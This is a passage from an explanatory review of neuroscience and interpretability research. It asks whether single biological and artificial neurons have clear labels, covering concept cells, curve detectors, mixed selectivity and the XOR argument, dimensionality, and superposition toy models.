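The best-known evidence comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), in which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported the Halle Berry neuron. They recorded from eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find where their seizures began. This region is important for memory and includes the hippocampus and amygdala.

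Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object whose picture had made at least one unit respond, along with other pictures. A unit counted as responsive if its firing after a picture was more than five standard deviations above the baseline average and included at least two spikes.

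They tested whether a unit responded to a person rather than to one photograph by comparing its firing to all pictures of that person with its firing to all other pictures. Their measure (the area under an ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the person draws more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. They called a unit "invariant" if it scored higher for the person than for any of 99 random groups of pictures.

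Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these were invariant. Of the 51, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. Their median score was 0.94. One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and at most very weakly to the other 80 pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, so the label "Jennifer Aniston" was not quite right. Eight of the 132 responsive units also responded to a person's written name and to no other name.

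One case suggests that the responses depended on what the patient thought a picture showed. A unit responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and photographs of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House.

"Unit" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere. Only 343 of the 993 units were single cells. The other 650 were "multi-units", in which the electrode picked up several cells that the researchers could not separate. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two people or things, but six of these were multi-units, which may have combined signals from two cells that each responded to only one. Only two of the 30 invariant single cells responded to a second person or thing.

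That low figure does not mean that such cells usually have only one preference. Quian Quiroga and colleagues say they are not claiming that single neurons code for only one thing. They could show only a tiny fraction of the things a patient might recognize, yet they found pictures that triggered a response surprisingly quickly. If a patient can recognize 10,000 people and things and a cell responds to just one of them, a random set of 94 pictures would have less than a 1% chance of including it. Yet about 13% of units responded to at least one picture. The comparison is rough, because the researchers favoured pictures that patients knew and retested the ones that had worked, but the gap is wide.

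The paper gives no number for how many things a cell might respond to. Quian Quiroga and colleagues later estimated statistically that about 0.1% of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or roughly a million, respond to any given image, and that each neuron may respond to a few dozen images (reported in Discover, 2009). These figures are consistent if a person can recognize 30,000 things, because the average neuron would then respond to 0.1% of them, or 30. On this estimate, a label such as "Jennifer Aniston neuron" would leave out most of what activates the cell.

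How much this matters depends on whether those things are related. When the researchers tested the Aniston cell again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, two Jedi from *Star Wars*. Researchers could give each cell a single, broader label, such as "Jedi" for the second. But if they widen the label whenever a new response turns up, they can hardly ever find that a cell lacks a single meaning. A better test would be to choose the broader label first and then predict which other pictures will activate the cell.

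It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images, so people do not seem to need these cells to see. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that these neurons tend not to represent sensory details, and that a full memory combines their activity with details represented elsewhere in the cortex. If so, concept cells may be unusually easy to label because of their region's role in memory.

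### Single units in artificial networks

Researchers can test a label in more ways in artificial networks, because they can read every weight and set any activation. An early and much-discussed example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels marking which reviews were favourable. After training, one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

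The researchers classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy using a threshold on that unit alone, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated reviews, and most of the reviews had the matching sentiment. So the unit signals sentiment and can affect the network's output. The experiments don't show that the other units lack information about sentiment, or that this unit carries no other information.

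The most thorough case from this period concerns curve detectors. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied them in a series of articles known as the Circuits work, beginning with *Zoom In* (2020). The detectors are units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and each responds to curves in a particular orientation. The researchers did not rely on top images alone. They combined several kinds of evidence:

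- Images that they optimized to activate a unit showed curves, as did the photographs that activated it most.
- Simple drawn curves activated the unit when they had the right orientation, which made it unlikely that it was responding to some texture or object that often comes with curves.
- When they rotated a curve, one detector's response faded as that of the next detector rose.
- The weights into the unit came from detectors of short lines and curves in the previous layers, arranged so that together they traced out the curve.
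- Later units that responded to circles and other rounded shapes took input from the curve detectors.
- The researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using their explanation as a guide, and its units behaved much like the originals.

These tests have different weaknesses, so a wrong label is unlikely to pass all of them. The photographs that activate the neuron most could share some property other than curves, but that wouldn't explain why the weights trace out a curve. The weights alone might suggest a curve detector that rarely works in practice, but the responses to photographs and drawings count against that. Few other neuron labels are this well supported, partly because the work takes so long. Curves are also an easy case because researchers can draw them and describe them geometrically. The same article describes another unit in the network that responded to cat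 faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so Olah and colleagues did not think that every neuron has one meaning.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported a closer counterpart of concept cells in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Its "Spider-Man neuron" responded to pictures of the character in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders and an image of the word "spider". These images share no simple visual pattern. Because CLIP links words with objects, it classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Like the cell that responded to two Jedi, the Spider-Man neuron seems to respond to a set of associated things, and the label "Spider-Man" names only some of them.

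These examples show that some units have clear meanings, but not how common such units are, because researchers write up the ones that stand out. When OpenAI scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, only about 0.3% of the explanations scored well. To show that single neurons generally stand for features, researchers have to count how many do so across a whole population of neurons.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

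Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, made such a count for two areas of the macaque visual system, V1 (the primary visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins) and V4 (an intermediate stage). They used "digital twins", which are artificial networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. A twin can process far more images than anyone could show to a monkey.

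For each of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. They used the lowest 15 only for neurons that normally fire enough for a drop to be visible. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each selected photograph. It then read the captions, without the images, and wrote one description of what drives the neuron and another of what suppresses it. One V4 neuron responded to round, glossy, eye-like shapes with bright highlights.

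The researchers tested whether new images made from the descriptions would have the predicted effect. Gemini turned each description into 15 varied prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, produced a picture from each. Because the descriptions specified position and angle poorly, the researchers then rotated the pictures through all angles, and shifted and resized them slightly, to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. They did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table gives the share of neurons that passed each threshold, measured against the responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

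| Area | Aim | Threshold | Neurons | Images from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Activate | Above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
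| V1 | Activate | Above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppress | Below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Suppress | Below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The descriptions of what drives a neuron worked about equally well in both areas, but descriptions of what suppresses one worked much worse in V1. Lad and colleagues speculate that a V1 neuron may fall silent for many different reasons, which one description can't cover. They also suggest that language and image generators may be too imprecise for properties such as an exact angle.

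They also asked whether neurons with similar descriptions have similar activity. For every pair of neurons, they measured the similarity of the descriptions and the similarity of the activity that the neurons' preferred images evoke. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, well above chance. Comparing the images directly gave higher correlations with activity, 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1. The descriptions therefore leave out much of what relates the neurons to one another.

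The descriptions agreed with decades of earlier experiments. V1 neurons preferred edges at particular angles, and V4 neurons preferred combinations of shape, colour and texture. This is reassuring for V1, because the method recovered the known answer even though the researchers gave it no prior knowledge of visual neuroscience. But their prompt did ask about properties such as orientation, size and contrast, so the language model had some guidance on what to describe.

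### Too few stimuli

Lad and colleagues say their results strengthen the case that single neurons, rather than populations, are the right unit of description, but do not settle the question. They suggest that earlier studies may have underestimated how many neurons have a clear meaning because they used only hundreds or thousands of images. If a neuron's preferred feature appears in one image in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 images will miss it about 90% of the time. The researcher will then see only weak responses to unrelated pictures and may conclude that the neuron has no interpretable preference. A set of 1.2 million images will contain about 120 examples of the feature.

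But a small set of stimuli can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested enough. A cell that responds to only one of the 14 or so people in a typical session of the Quian Quiroga experiment might also respond to people outside that group. Testing more stimuli can reveal a preference that a smaller set missed, or a second preference that makes the first label incomplete. To find a second preference, researchers have to look beyond the 15 most activating images.

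The high success rates in the monkey study are based on responses predicted by the digital twins. The researchers did not show the generated images to the monkeys. They also kept only neurons that the twins predicted fairly well, with a correlation above 0.4 on new images. That was 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4, so the 96.1% success rate in V4 means the test succeeded for about half of all the neurons recorded there. The excluded neurons may be just as easy to describe, or they may have the most complicated responses.

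Lad and colleagues also raise the concern that features common in ImageNet photographs may be easy for all of these models to handle, which would make the descriptions look better than they are. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin was built on a network already trained to process images, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with ImageNet. The random photographs went through the same twins and did much worse, so the models' ease with common features can't explain the whole result, but the success rate could be lower for other kinds of image.

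The comparison with random photographs may also favour the descriptions too much. The researchers say the score is for each neuron's best generated image. Any random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would exceed it about 54% of the time, even without rotation or resizing. The reported 8.8% must therefore come from a less favourable way of scoring the random images. The 99th percentile is a safer threshold, because the best of 15 random photographs would exceed it only about 14% of the time without rotation or resizing, far below the 84.4% for images made from the V4 descriptions.

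Even a perfect score would not show that a description is complete. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, and each description came from 15 of them. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to both eyes and bicycle wheels, but its top 15 photographs all show eyes. The description will cover only eyes, the generated pictures of eyes will activate the neuron, and the description will pass. A description that is too broad can also pass, because only the best generated image counts. If a neuron responds only to eyes but is described as responding to "round objects", a single generated picture containing something eye-like may be enough for the description to pass.

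## The case that mixing variables in one neuron is useful

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and colleagues have argued since about 2010 that neurons in higher brain areas combine variables because other neurons can use the combinations more easily. If they are right, the lack of a single-feature label doesn't mean that a neuron is noisy or that researchers have yet to find its real feature.

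One argument for mixing is that the brain has a limited number of cells. When monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for flexible behaviour, take part in it. As Fusi, Miller and Rigotti point out in *Why neurons mix* (2016), if each cell served only one task, a monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

### A rule that pure units cannot support

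The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), a rule that is true when exactly one of two things is true. Tye and colleagues give a natural case, in which a mouse smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, which suggests that that kind of fruit is safe to eat. The mouse then finds a banana or a strawberry. Let *a* be 1 if the breath smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana, and let *b* be 1 if the fruit is a strawberry and 0 if it is a banana. The mouse should reject the fruit when *a* and *b* differ.

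Suppose a downstream neuron has to signal "reject". The simplest model of such a neuron is a linear readout, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. If its inputs are two pure units, r1 = a and r2 = b, its weights must meet four conditions:

- a = 0, b = 0 (stay silent): 0 ≤ θ
- a = 1, b = 0 (fire): w1 > θ
- a = 0, b = 1 (fire): w2 > θ
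- a = 1, b = 1 (stay silent): w1 + w2 ≤ θ

The middle two conditions imply that w1 + w2 is greater than 2θ. Because θ can't be negative, w1 + w2 must also be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

A linear mixed unit, r3 = a + b, doesn't help, because giving it a weight of w3 has the same effect as adding w3 to both other weights. But a single nonlinear unit, r4 = ab, solves the problem.

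| a | b | a + b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The readout can now weight each pure unit by 1 and the nonlinear unit by −2, and fire when the sum exceeds 0.5.

The two pure units already carry all the information the mouse needs, but the nonlinear unit puts it in a form that a simple neuron can use. Fusi and colleagues compare this to the retina, which contains all the information needed to recognize an object, although the brain needs many further stages of processing to recognize it.

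The argument assumes that the readout is simple. A more complex circuit could compute XOR from pure units, but it would typically need an extra layer of neurons, some of them mixed. A single cell might also combine its inputs nonlinearly in its dendrites, the branches that receive them. In that case, the mixing would not appear in any neuron's firing rate.

### Dimensionality

Rigotti, Fusi and Miller generalize the example using dimensionality. Each condition in an experiment (such as strawberry breath followed by a banana) produces a pattern of average firing rates, which is a point in activation space. The dimensionality of the representation is the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to locate all the points.

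With the two pure units above, the four conditions form a square, so the dimensionality is 2. Adding the linear unit tilts the square but leaves it flat. Adding the nonlinear unit moves one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron with a dimensionality of 3. Researchers often count the points' offset from the origin as another dimension, which makes the totals 3 and 4. Counted this way, the maximum dimensionality equals the number of conditions if there are enough neurons.

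The advantage of nonlinear mixing over pure units grows as a task gets more complex. If a task has *n* variables with *k* values each, it has kⁿ conditions, and nonlinear mixing can produce up to kⁿ dimensions. Pure units and linear mixed units can produce at most *k* − 1 dimensions for each variable, plus one for the offset, or n(k − 1) + 1. For three variables with four values each, the limit is 64 dimensions with nonlinear mixing and 10 without it.

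Dimensionality determines how many rules a linear readout can follow. There are 16 ways to divide the mouse's four conditions into "fire" and "stay silent". A readout of pure units can implement 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite. With three binary variables, it can implement 104 of 256 divisions, and with four, only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. If the representation has the maximum dimensionality, a linear readout can implement every division.

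A high-dimensional representation also needs nonlinear units that respond to different combinations of variables, because a hundred copies of the unit *ab* together add only one dimension.

Units that mix variables can still be easy to label. If each of four units fires in exactly one of the mouse's four conditions, the representation has the maximum dimensionality, and every unit has a clear label, such as "strawberry breath, then banana". *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports cells much like these in mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. The reward's direction was the XOR of the two cues, and some neurons in the back of the cortex fired on only one type of trial. When such a cell fires, its activity identifies a particular combination of cues, so Fusi and colleagues' claim that the activity of a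 single mixed neuron means nothing by itself is too strong for these cells.

### A memory task in monkeys

The main evidence for the theory comes from a 2013 study by Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and colleagues. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects, then one of the other three, and had to remember both objects and their order. The researchers alternated between two memory tasks in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition task, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, the monkey saw three objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. With four options for the first object, three for the second and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

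Many of the cells had no simple label. One responded mostly to objects A and D, but only in the recall task and only when they came second, after object C.

The researchers tested whether the population carried information that individual neurons, described in the usual way, did not. Experimenters normally call a neuron selective for the task if its average response differs between recognition and recall. The researchers removed this "classical" selectivity by adding noise to each neuron's responses until the two averages were equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions.

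The task could still be decoded from the population. A simplified example with two cells shows how. Cell X fires when object A comes first in the recall task or object B comes first in the recognition task. Cell Y fires whenever A comes first. If A and B are equally common, each cell fires on half the trials in both tasks, so neither has classical selectivity for the task. But if both cells fire or neither does, the task must be recall, and if only one fires, it must be recognition.

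Before the researchers removed the selectivity, they could decode each variable with peak accuracy close to 100%. Afterwards, decoding accuracy for the task began at chance and rose during the trial, approaching the original level. This fits the theory, because a cell can't combine the task with an object before the monkey has seen one. The same analysis worked for the identity of the first and second objects. A researcher who labelled these neurons only by their average responses would have wrongly concluded that they carried no information about the task.

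The researchers measured dimensionality by counting how many of the possible divisions of the conditions a linear readout could learn, testing each division on trials not used in training. Random noise makes any set of points look high-dimensional, but a division that depends on noise fails on new trials. In the delay after the second object, the representation approached the maximum of 24 dimensions, enough for about 16.8 million divisions. Simulated pure neurons with similar noise produced fewer than 8 dimensions, or at most 256 divisions.

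For these figures, the researchers combined 237 cells recorded in different sessions, and they created larger populations by swapping the object names in real cells' responses. A cell's response to object A, for example, might become a new cell's response to object B. They checked that the swapping did not add artificial dimensions, but it assumes that the brain contains cells with the swapped preferences.

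Most cells were active in too many of the 24 conditions for each to be responding to just one, and the most selective cells contributed little to the dimensionality. The high dimensionality in this task therefore came mainly from cells that would be hard to label.

### Dimensionality and mistakes

If the monkeys rely on this high-dimensional code, its dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. The researchers tested this in the recall task, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The researchers could decode the two objects just as accurately on error trials, so a simple failure to see or remember the objects can't explain the mistakes.

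The researchers then split each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear part. When they removed the linear part, dimensionality was still lower on error trials. When they removed the nonlinear part, the difference almost disappeared. They also ruled out differences in average firing rate and variability as explanations.

This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing is related to performance, but it doesn't show that the loss of mixing causes mistakes. A lapse in attention, for instance, could disrupt the mixing and separately cause a mistake. To test for a causal role, researchers would have to disrupt only the nonlinear part of the responses.

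Later results also differ on how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions, though more in the prefrontal cortex. According to Vaccari and colleagues, that study also found less mixing for some variables, such as reward, than for others. A small amount of nonlinear mixing can still be important, since one unit was enough to solve the XOR problem, but the theory's strongest claims depend on having many neurons that mix variables nonlinearly in different ways.

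### Mixing from random connections

A brain or network can get nonlinear mixing by connecting neurons at random. Suppose two ReLU units receive the inputs *a* and *b* with different weights. One computes *a* − *b* and fires only for *a* without *b*, while the other computes *b* − *a* and fires only for *b* without *a*. A readout that adds their outputs computes XOR. With enough randomly weighted units, useful combinations like these turn up by chance, and only the readout's weights have to be learned.

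Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early neural network with a middle layer of randomly connected units. Fusi and colleagues cite a possible biological example in fruit flies, whose olfactory system appears to use random connections to represent smells in more dimensions.

Random networks mix variables extensively. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), a simulated network had 1,000 untrained units with fixed random connections, and 99.9% of them showed an interaction between the animal's choice and the phase of the task. Mixing in a neuron is therefore weak evidence that its particular mixture has a purpose, even if the network benefits from having many different mixtures.

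Real neurons also seem less random than these models. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections only partly explained the mixing in prefrontal recordings from monkeys. They got a better match by changing the connections with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, so experience probably shapes which mixtures a brain uses.

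### The cost of high dimensionality

High dimensionality makes conditions easy to tell apart, but can make it harder to apply what was learned in one condition to another. Suppose a readout of the four units that each respond to one combination of *a* and *b* is trained to detect *a*. If the training cases all have *b* = 0, the readout will give a positive weight to the unit for "*a* without *b*". When *b* is 1, that unit is silent, and training has not set useful weights for the two units that respond to those cases, so the readout performs at chance. A readout of the pure unit r1 = a would work in both cases without further training.

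Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied this trade-off in 2013 in networks with random connections. They varied the fraction of inputs to which each mixed neuron responds. When neurons respond to fewer inputs, similar inputs produce more distinct patterns, which helps the readout tell them apart. But noisy versions of the same input also produce more distinct patterns, so the readout generalizes less well. The best fraction was close to 0.1 in the realistic cases they analysed, but it depends on the task and can be much higher when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in the smooth control of movement.

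The effect of noise depends on its source. In their 2013 study of monkeys, Rigotti and colleagues argued that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive than pure ones to variation unrelated to the task, since it can enter the mixture too. But Palmer and Freedman argue that nonlinear mixing may help the brain send information reliably through unreliable neurons.

Suppose the brain uses 20 spikes to signal two binary variables. In a pure code, each variable has one unit per value, and the unit for the current value fires 10 spikes. Two conditions that differ in one variable then differ by 10 spikes in each of two units. In a mixed code, each condition has its own unit, which fires all 20 spikes, so any two conditions differ by 20 spikes in each of two units. If each unit is about equally noisy, the mixed code is harder to misread. The two arguments are compatible because one concerns variation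 that enters the mixture and the other concerns noise in the neurons that transmit it.

### How learning changes the mixture

If high dimensionality helps with unfamiliar rules but hurts generalization, a brain might use it early in learning and then stop using it. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* by starting their recordings on the first day that two macaques encountered an XOR rule. Each trial showed blue or green, and then a square or a diamond. Blue squares and green diamonds led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but they showed what they had learned by looking away early on trials that would bring no reward.

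The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons during training and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, the neurons' preferences for colour, shape and the XOR combination were spread out as if at random, and a linear readout could decode all three. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had worsened, while decoding of the XOR combination had not changed significantly. The width of the shapes, which never affected the reward, also became harder to decode.

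The neurons' preferences had moved towards the one combination of colour and shape that predicted the reward. Some neurons became easier to label as they became more specialized, but the best label was a combination such as "blue square or green diamond" rather than a colour or a shape. The label could also have been "reward coming", since the combination predicted the reward exactly.

Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. They looked at the neurons' activity after the colour appeared but before the shape, when the monkey couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming. At first, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between pink and khaki (the correlation was −0.15). By the end, the correlation had risen to 0.37. A readout trained on one pair of colours also worked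 better on the other pair than it had at the start. The neurons had come to represent what the colour meant for the task, whichever pair it came from.

This seems to conflict with the 2013 result, in which well-trained monkeys had a representation with almost the maximum dimensionality. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their monkeys saw a single, complete task from the first session, whereas monkeys in many earlier studies learned in steps or switched between tasks. For those monkeys, information that was irrelevant at one time became relevant at another, which gave them a reason to keep representing it. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the training while keeping the task the same.

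Neurons that mix variables linearly can still support generalization. Tye and colleagues describe a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise. A readout trained on written praise can use the same cell for spoken praise. The cell can count as linearly mixed, but "praise" is still a good label for it.

### Where mixing occurs and how the brain limits it

A cell that needs both a cue and a context to reach its threshold mixes them nonlinearly. Tye and colleagues show that the same basic circuit can also produce the other kinds of neuron. If only the cue signal can push the cell past its threshold, its response is pure. If either signal can do so alone and the response rises in proportion to their sum, the mixing is linear. A cell's class therefore depends on the strength of its inputs and its threshold, as well as on which cells connect to it.

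They expect pure selectivity mainly where the brain receives sensory signals and where it sends motor commands. A cell that relays a signal from the eye's light receptors needs accuracy more than flexibility. The amygdala, which helps animals react to threats and rewards, lies in between. About 10 to 15% of its neurons respond to a cue that predicts a shock, compared with 30 to 40% in the prefrontal cortex, where each cell's signal is noisier. How informative labels are in one region may therefore not predict how informative they are in another.

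The brain can't mix all variables together, however. *V* binary variables produce 2ⱽ conditions, and reaching the maximum dimensionality takes at least that many neurons. Twenty variables would require more than a million. If they belong to two separate tasks with ten variables each, and the brain mixes only variables from the same task, 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons could be enough.

Tye and colleagues propose that the brain uses gating to control which variables are mixed at a given moment. Rhythmic electrical activity could make one group of input cells more likely to fire together, while chemicals such as dopamine could make some cells more responsive and others less so. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, dopamine strengthens signals about unpleasant events in cells that project to one part of the brainstem. There is evidence that both mechanisms affect neural activity, but their role in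 selecting mixtures is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, a neuron with unchanged connections can respond to different things when the animal's state changes, so its label would have to specify that state.

### Labelled neurons on a continuum

Even where mixing is common, some neurons respond to only one variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that were selective only for a number or only for a decision, alongside neurons that combined them. It suggests that the strongly selective cells could be important nodes in the network. On this view, labels are still useful despite mixed selectivity, because they describe some neurons well.

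Vaccari and colleagues accept that some neurons respond almost entirely to one variable, but see them as one end of a continuum. If each cell combines variables in different proportions, a few will by chance be dominated by a single variable. They suggest that the Jennifer Aniston neuron may be an example.

If cells' sensitivities to different variables are independent draws from the same bell curve, some cells will be nearly pure by chance. Here, a cell is nearly pure if its combined sensitivity to everything else is less than 18% of its sensitivity to its main variable. By a rough calculation, about 22% of cells will meet this standard with two variables (53 out of 237), but fewer than 5% will with three (about 11). A researcher who tests only two variables could therefore find dozens of apparently specialized neurons in a population without any specialization.

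The same calculation supports Vaccari and colleagues' warning that a cell may look pure because nobody has tested it enough, since each new variable may reveal mixing. But the warning can't settle the matter by itself, because someone could name another untested variable for any pure neuron, however thorough the experiment. A fairer test compares the number of nearly pure cells with the number that random mixing would produce. Even a clear excess would be compatible with a flexible code, since *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports that neurons form distinct groups in a few sensory areas of the cortex, but that a linear readout can separate conditions almost as well as possible in every area, including those.

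## The case that features are directions shared among neurons

A neuron can also look mixed because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions can't all line up with single neurons. On this view, labels belong to directions, and a neuron responds to several unrelated features because their directions lie close to its axis.

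### From distributed representations to superposition

The idea goes back to work on neural networks in the 1980s. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread its representation of a concept over several units. Hinton showed that year that networks can learn such "distributed" representations. Also in 1986, Paul Smolensky treated a network's activity as a point with coordinates in two systems, one with an axis for each unit and one with an axis for each concept.

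Unlike a change of coordinates, superposition makes room for more concepts than units. It does this by dropping the requirement that the concepts' axes be at right angles. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed this into a testable hypothesis. They had some reason to think features are directions. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Directions are also easy for a network to use, because a neuron's weighted sum can read out any direction in one step.

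### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each of the *n* numbers in the input *x* stands for one feature. It is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has only *m* units, fewer than the number of features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written *Wi*, is the direction of feature *i*. The network uses the same directions to store the features and to read them out, and *b* is a set of adjustable constants. Training minimizes the error

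L = Σ Ii (xi − x′i)²

summed over features and inputs, where *Ii* is the importance of feature *i*.

In one example, the network had five features of different importance and two hidden units. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had hidden units.

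Shi and colleagues use a smaller case to show why rare features can share a dimension with little error. Suppose two features are each independently present (1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (0), and a single hidden unit outputs h = f1 − f2. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless the features occur together, in which case they cancel and both readings are 0. The expected squared error is 2p². If the unit stored only the first feature and the network always read the second as 0, the error would be *p*. For features present in 5% of inputs, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

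The nonlinear function is essential here because the best linear readout of the same unit can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between directions:

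W1 = (1, 0), W2 = (−0.5, 0.87), W3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, Wi · Wj, which here is cos 120° = −0.5 for every pair. When one feature is present at strength 1, it adds −0.5 to the readout of each of the other two. The table shows the result with *b* set to 0.

| Features present | Hidden units | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
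|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes all the interference and the readout is exact. When two are present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no features. But if each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.7% of them. The expected squared error is then about 0.004, compared with 0.05 if the network dropped the third feature.

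Each hidden unit responds to at least two of the features. The first unit responds most to feature 1, so the usual methods would label it "feature 1". That label correctly describes the unit's strongest response but leaves out its output of −0.5, which either feature 2 or feature 3 could produce. Because this hidden layer applies no nonlinear function to its units, training could equally well produce the triangle at another angle, with different labels for both units.

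In a larger model with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the features often formed small groups of this kind, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles. If real networks do the same, a neuron may combine features because they rarely occur together, which would explain why the inputs it responds to most strongly seem unrelated. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy model, and that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

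A network with superposition can still have neurons with clear labels. In the toy model, the network may drop a feature, store it in superposition or give it a dimension of its own, depending on how important and rare the feature is. Even when all features are equally important, as in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network may superpose some and leave others out. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out that some preferences of visual neurons, such as those of face-selective cells, are strikingly similar across individuals and species. This suggests that prominent features reliably get their own neurons, which would fit the clear cases that supporters of the single-neuron view cite.

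### Mixed neurons without a shortage

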